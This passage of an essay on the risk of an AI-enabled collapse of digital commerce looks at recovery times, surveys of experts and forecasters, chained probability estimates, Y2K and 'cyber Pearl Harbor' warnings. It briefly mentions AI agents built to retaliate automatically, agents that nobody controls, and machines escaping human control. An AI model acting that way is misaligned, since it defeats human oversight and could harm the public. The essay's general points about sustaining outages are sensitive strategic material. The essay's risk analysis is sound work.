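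It would be worse if the replacements failed too. Tangermann mentions several Anthropic papers that raised doubts about methods designed to resist quantum computers. If banks lost faith in every such method, they could still agree on secret keys in person and send them by courier, as they did before the internet. That could restore large transfers between banks within days or weeks, but it would be far too slow for a shopper buying from an unfamiliar website.

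### Software that people stop trusting

In Hanson's scenario, enough cheap hacking could cause a collapse by making customers and companies give up much of their software, even without one enormous attack. He also imagines false sales overwhelming credit card companies.

The disruption could easily last for years, since nobody can quickly rewrite most of the world's software. A severe collapse is less likely, because businesses can choose which systems to give up. A supermarket that considered its software unsafe would drop its loyalty app and self-checkout long before its ordering system. Shopping would be slower and less convenient, and prices would probably rise, but there would still be food on the shelves.

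Sudden fear would be more dangerous. Co-op and Colonial Pipeline both shut down systems that the attackers hadn't damaged, and a government or card network might do the same on a much larger scale if it couldn't tell which terminals were safe. But every day of a shutdown costs money and makes customers angrier, so the pressure to restart grows. A precautionary shutdown of payments could plausibly last for days. It could last for months only if people thought that using the system was worse than having none, for example because the account records kept changing.

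### Keeping systems down for months

Duration is the hardest requirement to meet. Even an absurdly large single attack would probably not cause a long enough collapse. Suppose it wiped a billion computers, more than 100 times as many as crashed in the CrowdStrike accident, and each took a technician two hours to rebuild. Five million technicians working eight hours a day would finish in 50 days. They would presumably start with banks, warehouses and telecoms companies, so the worst shortages should ease well before that. These figures are only illustrative, and the 50-day estimate depends on technicians being able to get to work, buy food and download clean software.

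They also assume that good backups exist. An attacker who spent months inside a network might destroy the backups first, as Leon Panetta feared, or quietly corrupt the records so that nobody knew which copy to trust. Restoring a backup also restores the old security flaw, so engineers have to fix it before they reconnect. The safest backups are offline, regularly tested and hard to alter. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists spare capacity and rapid repair plans among the ways to limit the harm after AI has helped someone attack infrastructure. Both would shorten an outage even if prevention failed.

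Separate payment systems also help limit how far a collapse could spread. India, China, Brazil and Kenya have large ones of their own, and an attack on American card networks wouldn't automatically stop them. AI could make it easier to prepare a separate attack on each one, but the attacks would all have to work at about the same time, because the first would put everyone else on alert.

An attacker who wanted the outage to last would have to keep coming back. A simple formula shows how often:

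share of firms down = rebuilding time ÷ (rebuilding time + time until the next successful attack)

If a firm takes ten days to rebuild, as Maersk did, an attacker who wants to keep half of all firms down at any time must hit each one again about ten days after it recovers. Over six months, that takes nine successful attacks on every firm. If AI cut rebuilding time to two days, it would take 45. If spare parts were scarce and rebuilding took 60 days, one or two would be enough. Attacks that physically break equipment are therefore much better at causing long outages than attacks that wipe data, but they are harder to carry out in many places.

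Nine rounds may be hard to carry out, even for software that can run continuously. The second wave of refrigeration attacks came within three weeks, but it hit shops that had left their controllers exposed. A company that had just lost everything would probably reconnect more cautiously. Each round also uses up flaws, because engineers who find out how the attackers got in can fix that flaw everywhere. An attacker with enough undiscovered flaws could still keep going for a long time, which is why the slow pace of open-source repair matters so much.

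Few attackers would want to cause such a collapse. Criminals would lose their income from cybercrime, which Saxe estimates does between $500 billion and $1 trillion in damage a year, and governments need trade. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Saxe, argued that the United States and China have strong reasons not to shut down each other's power plants and hospitals. Saxe agreed about peacetime but pointed out that countries use their weapons in wartime.

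A long and deliberate campaign therefore seems most likely during a major war, when the countries involved might also be close to using nuclear weapons. Even then, each side would want to disrupt its enemy's commerce while protecting its own, so a worldwide collapse would be an odd goal. The exceptions are attackers with little to lose, such as a terrorist group or a government about to fall, and AI agents built to retaliate automatically, which would continue despite the damage to the world economy unless someone had designed them to stop.

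AI would also speed up the repairs. Models can already search code, suggest fixes and watch for intruders, and in October Anthropic widened security professionals' access to its strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. But most people reach these models through cloud services, which a collapse might take down. A company can keep an open-weight model on its own machines and run it offline, so a repair crew that had been cut off could still use it, though the same independence makes these models hard to control when attackers have them. One reader of Hanson's post wrote that their firm was already setting some machines aside offline and planning for all its internet-connected PCs to be down for months.

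## What experts and forecasters estimate

Tests of hacking skill and records of past repairs suggest what could happen but not how likely it is, so several research groups have asked people to estimate the probability. The published estimates for AI catastrophes range from 0.01% to 70%, largely because the questions describe very different events.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and give their reasons, then see everyone else's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

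Each expert rated only the risks in their own field. They were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years if nobody took new precautions against AI, according to MIT FutureTech, a research group that put the results online. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

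For "weapons and cyberattacks", the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 28%. The average fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

The 21% covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and armed robots as well as cyberattacks, so it isn't the chance of a cyber catastrophe alone. The experts didn't say how much of the risk came from each, but biology could account for a good part of it. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median forecast of 46 biology and biosecurity experts was that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI passed certain tests. At 1.5% a year, the risk over five years is about 7%. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the 21% because the two surveys used different thresholds.

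The money threshold causes more trouble. The world produces $100 billion of goods and services in about eight hours, so an attack could pass the threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks on their list already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that experts may have pictured whichever kind of harm was easiest to put a number on. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one panellist who complained about a lower level of the scale, which starts at $1 million. The panellist pointed out that if AI put 200 graphic designers out of work for a year, their lost pay would pass that mark even if society as a whole was better off.

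### How the threshold changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict rare events, runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who predicted world events with unusual accuracy in earlier contests). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

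The same panel thought mass death much less likely. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years.

Many surveys pair deaths with money, as the legal and company definitions do, and the implied price of a life varies even more widely. The table adds a question about AI malfunctions from the forecasting website Metaculus, where volunteers earn points for accuracy. It appeared in October 2025 alongside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc.* (2023).

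| Forecast | Deaths | Money | Implied price per death | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, any AI-driven event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | 62% by 2050 (experts) |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million | 40% before 2032 |
| Saeri and colleagues, AI weapons and cyberattacks | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 21% over five years |
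| Forecasting Research Institute, any AI-driven catastrophe | 10% of humanity | None | None | 1 to 5% by 2050 (experts) |

The Institute's panel also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 16%, which is not far from the 21% that Saeri's experts gave for roughly the same period, even though one survey required 50 deaths and the other a million. The most likely explanation is that people in both surveys were mostly thinking about the $100 billion. The similarity is only weak evidence for this, because the panels differed and so did the kinds of AI harm they considered.

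A cyberattack could do enough economic damage to count as catastrophic in the Delphi study while causing far fewer deaths than the study's other threshold requires. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the British research centre GovAI, estimates that an attack on the American grid would have to leave about 100 million people without electricity for a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far, and the attackers would need to coordinate strikes on dozens or hundreds of targets. At the death rate from New York's 2003 blackout, about 40 per million people per week, such an attack would kill around 4,000 people, or 0.4% of the number needed to meet the study's death threshold.

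Forecasters can be almost certain of a "catastrophe" without expecting mass death if the definition includes a level of financial loss that the usual run of expensive accidents would eventually reach.

### Nuclear war and AI at the same threshold

A fair comparison uses the same threshold of harm and the same end date for both dangers. The best source for such a comparison is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, AI and disease. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates are dated.

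For both nuclear weapons and AI, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Cause | Experts, by 2030 | Experts, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2030 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 8% | 0.5% | 4% |
| AI | 0.35% | 12% | 0.01% | 2.13% |

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as AI catastrophe by 2100. The experts thought AI catastrophe more likely. But different experts estimated each risk, and only 12 of them were nuclear specialists.

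The AI figures also cover every way that AI might kill people, including engineered diseases and machines that escape human control, so a collapse of digital commerce could account for only part of them. The superforecasters' numbers therefore imply that such a collapse is less likely than a nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity. The experts' numbers don't show which is more likely, because nobody asked the experts to divide their 12% by cause.

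A newer and larger survey on nuclear risk has no equivalent for AI. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among a sample of the American public. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the study's two surveys. Ten million deaths is a sensible threshold for this comparison because even the smallest India–Pakistan war in the famine simulations would exceed it, while a single bomb probably wouldn't.

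The Delphi study's 21% for an AI attack isn't directly comparable with that 5% for nuclear war. The nuclear question covers a period four times as long, sets a death threshold ten times as high, and doesn't count financial losses.

Forecasts that look comparable can still be inconsistent. In 2022, the median superforecaster estimated a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, another group of superforecasters estimated a 1% chance that they would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The second death toll is far lower, so its probability should be higher, and the deadline being five years earlier can't explain much of the difference. The gap probably reflects who took part and how they approached the question. When probabilities are this small, a twofold difference between surveys deserves little weight.

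According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019), estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range "from zero to certainty".

### Forecasts of a cyber catastrophe

The most relevant cyber forecast is about worms, programs like NotPetya that spread between computers by themselves and wipe or lock data. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with only 17 to 21 people answering each time. They asked how likely it was that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, which is roughly the damage NotPetya caused.

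Respondents considered one version of the year in which AI stopped improving and another in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to write the rare and powerful kind of attack code that made NotPetya possible. For the second version, the median expert gave 41% and the median superforecaster 15%. These were 3.5 and 3 times their estimates for the first, which implies that they gave about 12% and 5% if AI stopped improving.

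The probabilities were much lower for greater damage. Assuming no further AI progress, the median expert put the chance of worms doing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year at 0.095%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%. Raising the damage threshold a hundredfold cut the probability by a factor of roughly 50 to 125, though the two questions were not quite parallel, since the lower threshold applied to a single worm and the higher one to a year's total. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for one attack. The $11.5 trillion loss in the worked example is about 77 times that.

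The median expert in this survey expected hackers to get that much help from AI in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative because of Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026 they didn't think AI had reached the survey's threshold, since nobody had publicly released a model that strong without safeguards, but they couldn't rule out that an open-weight equivalent would reach it. If open models stay about six months behind, one as capable as Mythos Preview should appear about now.

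Three other forecasts have already run their course:

- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. A two-hour outage or a $1 million loss would have been enough. The 67 forecasters finished at 4%, and it didn't happen.
- Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether an AI cyberattack would get the blame for such a disaster before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave 1%, and it didn't happen.
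- The 132 people who answered the Metaculus question about a major cyberattack that made important use of AI language models before 2025 gave it 0%, and it didn't happen.

This record is accurate, but we can learn little from it. RAND's 4% was the last forecast before the deadline, when there was hardly any time left for an attack. Someone who always predicts that no disaster will happen will usually be right, but will miss the disasters that do happen. The questions also required proof that AI was involved. The attack on French refrigerators came three months after RAND's deadline, and it might not have counted even with a later deadline, because early reports did not confirm that AI played a role.

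### Who answers, and how the question reaches them

Experts usually give higher probabilities of disaster than superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a tenth of humanity dying from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. It also reports that few people changed their minds, even though participants were offered money for persuading others.

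The gap has at least two possible explanations. Experts know more about the mechanisms, so they may see dangers that generalists miss. They may also have chosen their field because it worried them. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement unusually concerned with such catastrophes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues warn of a similar problem in the Delphi study, where some experts had volunteered and all of them rated the risks they worked on.

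However, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts on the 2026 question about 50 deaths or $100 billion. The two groups seem to disagree most about extreme events that have never happened.

The public's estimates also differ from the experts', but not in a consistent direction. Americans gave nuclear catastrophe twice the probability that experts did, while the public gave the smaller AI event about half the experts' probability. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, compared 400 American voters with 120 AI researchers and found that the voters rated the risks as likelier and worse. Of the 8,000 researchers who were emailed, 1.5% agreed to take part, so those surveyed may not be typical of their field either.

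The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of people asked. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the organisers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers, or the percentage format may have raised the original ones, since people rarely think in thousandths of a per cent. Specialists are presumably harder to sway, but asking them only for percentages could still inflate their estimates of small risks.

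### The missing track record

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Researchers can check this for weather forecasters, who make hundreds of such predictions, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. If no nuclear catastrophe occurs by 2045, that outcome will be consistent with both the experts' estimate of 5% and the superforecasters' estimate of 1%. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

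The tournament's shorter-term questions offer a partial substitute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 questions whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

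That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' very low 2022 estimates of AI risk. It is a weaker reason to adopt the experts' high estimates, because predicting how fast AI will improve is a different skill from predicting whether a supermarket can restock without its computers. The organisers found no link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

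None of these surveys or forecasting questions covers the event at issue, a months-long collapse of digital commerce across many countries. The Lloyd's payments scenario comes closest, with a 0.12% chance of an attack that costs $16 trillion. But that estimate comes from modellers in 2023, and it doesn't include how long payments would be down. Halstead and Righetti put the chance of worms causing trillions of dollars of damage in a single year at about 0.1%, also without specifying a duration.

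To make a useful forecast, forecasters would have to specify how widespread, severe and long the collapse would be, and estimate deaths and financial losses separately. It would also help to ask them about smaller events, such as card payments failing for three days in two large countries at once, because they could build a track record on these within a few years.

A prediction market would probably understate the risk of a full collapse. People in these markets bet money on an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Anyone who won a bet on the collapse would need a working payment system to collect, so traders would pay less for that bet.

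## How to test a confident estimate

No survey has covered a months-long collapse of digital commerce, so anyone who calls such a collapse "90% likely" or "practically impossible" is giving a personal judgement. A reader can test that judgement by listing the events that would all have to happen and estimating how likely each one is.

### Four steps to 10 million deaths

Suppose the claim is that an AI-enabled collapse of digital commerce will kill more than 10 million people within ten years. The table splits this claim into four steps and gives the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the probability of the whole claim. The four probabilities are invented to illustrate the method.

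| Step | Lower inputs | Higher inputs | Times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI against businesses in many countries | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Payments, ordering and shipping fail in many countries at once | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| The failure lasts more than a month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| It kills more than 10 million people | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 |
| All four | 0.0003 | 0.019 | 64 |

Two sensible people could hold these two sets of views, and one would put the risk at about 1 in 3,300 and the other at about 1 in 50. Hardly any of the gap comes from the first step, how widely attackers will use AI. Settling that disagreement would change one of the estimates by a third at most, whereas settling how fast engineers can repair things could change it fourfold.

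If the deaths are left out, the higher inputs give a 0.096 chance of a failure lasting more than a month. The more worried person could truthfully tell a newspaper that there is nearly a 10% chance of a collapse, but readers who pictured something like a nuclear war would be imagining an event only a fifth as likely.

The same calculation can be run backwards, to find how likely each step must be for an overall estimate to hold. For the whole claim to be 90% likely, the four steps must average about 97% each. Someone that confident must be almost sure that the failure would outlast a month and that it would then kill 10 million people, although no study has found a payments failure that killed people on a large scale. "Practically impossible" is also a demanding estimate, because if it means one in a million, and wide malicious use is nearly certain, the other three steps must average 1%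 each.

If you make only one guess for each step, you can't see how lopsided the result can be. Suppose a reader thinks the lower and higher inputs are equally likely at every step. The 16 possible combinations average 0.0044, but ten are below that, and the two highest account for almost half of the average. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead in this way when the inputs are very uncertain. The average is still the right number for calculating expected deaths, even though it isn't typical.

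### Stories that hide their steps

People rarely do this multiplication when they hear a good story. One story might be "hackers stop card payments across Europe for a month". A longer version might be "hackers working for a cornered government stop card payments across Europe for a month, supermarkets close, and riots spread from Naples to Warsaw". The longer version can't be more likely, because the short one is true whenever the long one is. It may still feel more likely because it is easier to picture. The decision-making website Farnam Street quotes a passage from Leonard Mlodinow's *The Drunkard's Walk* which says that details that fit our mental picture make a scenario seem more real, even though every uncertain detail makes it less probable.

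In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson describes disaster scenarios as a tactic for drawing attention to cyber-threats, and he considers them unrealistic. But scenarios can also be useful. Lloyd's, for example, used one to estimate the cost of an attack on a payments system. A reader can test a scenario by breaking it into steps and asking how likely each step is to follow from the one before.

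People who are confident about an early step also tend to become confident about the later ones. VandeHei and Allen report that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a way of life. They may well be right, but even if disruptions are frequent, each one could end within a week.

### Chains that come out too low

Breaking a claim into steps can also make a likely event look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by listing six stages and giving him a 50% chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, the remaining two stages implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

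Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks people who use this method tend to make three mistakes, and all of them could affect the chain above.

The most important mistake to check for is estimating each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that attackers are very strong, with a large stock of undiscovered flaws. Strong attackers have a 55% chance of causing a simultaneous failure and, if they do, a 55% chance of making it last more than a month. For weak attackers, both chances are 5%. Averaged over the two kinds of attacker, each chance is 10%, and multiplying these averages puts the chance of a simultaneous failure lasting more than a month at 1%. The correct figure is 3.25%, because a simultaneous failure would be evidence that the attackers were strong, and strong attackers are more likely to make it last.

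Another mistake is to overlook other routes to a simultaneous failure. A faulty update could cause one without any malice, and so could AI agents that nobody controls. If three other routes were each as likely as the lower estimate of 0.0003, adding them to that estimate would give a total of about 0.0012.

People also tend to give each step in an argument a middling probability, so anyone can shrink an estimate by adding steps. A sceptic might say that a failure would last more than a month only if backups failed, spare parts ran short, attackers returned and governments mishandled the response. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. But scarce parts alone might be enough, so the four may not all be necessary. Adding routes to disaster can likewise inflate an estimate. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one happens.

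Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't reason this way at all, and several readers disagreed. One asked whether the fallacy was breaking an event into stages or only making particular mistakes while doing so. Another, who had taken part in a forecasting contest called the Good Judgement Project, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Yudkowsky had also called Jeff Kaufman's 30-step estimate of the chances of reviving frozen people "ridiculous". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), describing Yudkowsky's essay as being about a way to "screw up predictive modeling".

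The critics seem right that splitting an estimate into steps is a sound method when forecasters use it carefully. Without the steps, a reader has only the story to judge. But a chain of four steps is much less prone to error than one of thirty, and forecasters should estimate each step again after imagining that the earlier ones have already happened.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful chain gives the probability of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility:

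risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument behind the estimate of 0.0003 is wrong, and that in that case the risk is 2%. The total risk is then 0.0003 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.0013, which is more than four times the original estimate. Over three-quarters of that total comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

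A 5% chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a model suggesting that if all journals checked biomedical papers as closely as the top journals do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Flaws are more common than that, because many flawed papers don't need retracting. They also cite a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

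"Probing the Improbable" separates mistakes in calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. Someone estimating the risk to digital commerce could make a similar mistake by correctly multiplying the probabilities that banks, shops and warehouses would fail, but forgetting that all three rely on one telecoms company.

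Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for mistakes tends to raise it. The same correction lowers very high estimates. If an argument for a 90% risk has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 2% if it is wrong, the total risk is 46%.

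The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. With 20% instead of 2%, the total in the first example would be about 1%, and with 0.03% it would equal the original estimate. Someone who wants a frightening answer can get one by choosing a high number, so they should have to defend it like any other input. A better remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, because both would have to fail before the estimate was badly wrong.

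### Thirty years without a collapse

Sceptics can point out that people have bought and sold things online for about thirty years, and digital commerce has never collapsed in many countries at once. If the chance of a collapse were the same every year, the probability of no collapse in thirty years would be (1 − yearly chance)³⁰.

| Yearly chance of a collapse | Chance of 30 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 10 years |
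|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 65% |
| 5% | 21% | 40% |
| 2% | 55% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% |

Thirty years without a collapse make a constant yearly chance above about 10% hard to believe, but they are compatible with anything lower. At a yearly chance of 2%, thirty years without a collapse would be more likely than not, and there would still be almost a one-in-five chance of a collapse in the next decade. Ruling out a yearly chance of 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 years without a collapse.

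The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, which it surely hasn't. In 1996 most shops could have carried on without the internet. AI may have changed the rate again. *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) discusses how AI is speeding up both the discovery of software flaws and their use in attacks. If the rate changed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, there is less than a year of relevant experience. The new rate could be lower than the old one, since defenders have AI too, but thirty years of history can't show whether it is.

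For some disasters, a clean record is even weaker evidence. Ord and colleagues describe a safety argument for particle accelerators that relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. But nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so all observers find that their own planet has survived. This bias matters little for digital commerce, because most people would live through a collapse and remember it.

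Smaller failures provide a better test. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory that predicts a rare disaster also predicts the right number of common, milder ones. Someone who gives a month-long failure across many countries a 10% chance each year should presumably expect week-long national failures quite often. None of the accidents and cyberattacks described earlier stopped a whole country's payments for a week.

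### The year 2000

Forecasters faced a similar question about the Y2K problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900. People feared that this common-cause failure would cascade through banks, power companies and suppliers.

Edward Yardeni, a well-known Wall Street economist, put the chance of a severe global recession caused by the Year 2000 computer glitch at 30% in July 1997, 40% that November and 60% in March 1998. By July 1998 he had raised it to 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998). Yardeni (1998), in *Year 2000 Recession?*, admitted there was "nothing scientific about my assessment". He relied mostly on the US government's reports about its own repairs. He had no similar reports for businesses, and assumed that the government's slow progress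 was more typical than exceptional.

Those reports were evidence for one step, that programmers would miss the deadline. He couldn't learn from them how many unrepaired systems would fail, how quickly staff would work around the failures, or whether the disruption would cause a recession. Other economists had the same reports and weren't persuaded. John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K programme, reported a consensus that the economy would lose only two- or three-tenths of a per cent, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*.

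The recession didn't come. On 3 January 2000, Yardeni said that if the next few days went smoothly, "I'll say I was wrong" (IndustryWeek, *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely*). One miss doesn't prove that his 70% estimate was unreasonable. He also deserves some credit for giving a number and a date, saying in advance which government report would make him raise his estimate, and conceding quickly.

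People still disagree about why so little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the estimated $100 billion Americans had spent on repairs was necessary. Peter de Jager, one of the first people to publicise the problem, told The Irish Times that organisations paid because their systems had stopped working when tested with "00" dates.

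Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence is that countries and firms that did much less had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, most of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and many small firms planned to fix problems as they appeared. Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages to cost $US1.1 trillion* reported that the CIA official Lawrence Gershwin had told the Senate to expect "significant" failures in Russia, Ukraine, China and Indonesia.

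Quiggin also thinks sceptics had enough evidence for their view before 1 January 2000. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations' computers began working with the 2000 financial year, and 65% on or after 1 January. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so widespread critical failures in 2000 were already unlikely.

The Senate committee, which had expected more trouble abroad, suggested that other countries had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders knew, and had learned from the countries that started early. Quiggin replies that if copying was that easy, the early starters should have waited too. But somebody had to make the repairs first, and a country that installs a corrected program benefits from the repair even if it didn't pay for it.

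Both sides can be partly right. De Jager's account is good evidence that repairs prevented real failures in particular organisations. Italy is good evidence that leaving some repairs unfinished would not have caused a global disaster. The forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and factory equipment, support the second point. Their projected failure rate, just one input to the overall estimate, fell from 2–3% in late 1998 to 0.001% a year later, a drop of at least 2,000-fold.

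Y2K should make people more sceptical of claims that scattered computer failures will cascade through an economy. In surveys, over 70% of American companies reported Y2K glitches before the date change, and the public had noticed almost none of them. But Y2K is weak evidence about AI-enabled attacks, because attackers, unlike a date bug, can choose the most damaging targets and strike again after engineers have fixed the systems.

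### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Yardeni's forecast had a date, so everyone could see that it had failed. Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise digital attack as shocking as Japan's 1941 attack on the American fleet, have usually had no date. The phrase goes back to 1991. In January 1997 a Pentagon advisory group warned that the country might one day face "an electronic Pearl Harbor" and recommended spending $3 billion over five years to protect defence networks (Government Executive, 1997). Sceptics responded almost at once, and *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called the government's evidence "shaky at best".

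Leon Panetta's 2012 warning was unusually specific. RealClearPolicy's *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn’t* (2020) quotes him describing an attack that "would cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and would paralyse the nation. Physics Today's *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (2012) reports that he included financial networks among the targets. He was still giving the warning in 2019.

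In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the title phrase through 25 years of American debate. They found that government officials did the most to spread it, often without evidence and without saying clearly who would attack. In their summary for C4ISRNET (2019), they argued that fear of such an attack did harm, because officials were watching power stations while Russia prepared to use hacked emails to interfere in the 2016 election.

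It is hard to tell whether a warning has come true if it doesn't define the event. By December 2020 some commentators believed that a cyber Pearl Harbor had happened twice in two months, though nothing had paralysed the country. RealClearPolicy remarked that such an event "would be tough to miss".

Defenders of the warning have a reasonable case too. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, told The Christian Science Monitor that any country with strong cyber-espionage could cause something that felt like Pearl Harbor, if people judged adversaries "by capabilities rather than intent". That may be true, but countries don't do everything they are able to do. A warning can also help to prevent what it predicts. In *How Leon Panetta’s ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ warning shaped Cyber Command*, Stone credits Panetta's speech with influencing American cyber strategy. Nobody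 can say what would have happened without the speech, and there is no comparison case, as Italy was for Y2K.

Similar warnings continued in 2026. More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks, according to CBS News. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, describes AI companies rehearsing for a catastrophe they expect within 6 to 12 months, probably a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. He thinks this repeats predictions that have failed for thirty years.

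That history doesn't refute the new warnings, which rest on hacking tests that weren't available to earlier officials. The companies have also set a deadline, so if they say exactly what would count as the prediction coming true, anyone can check it by October 2027.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of this kind. Their argument, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about human extinction, but much of it applies to a collapse of digital commerce.

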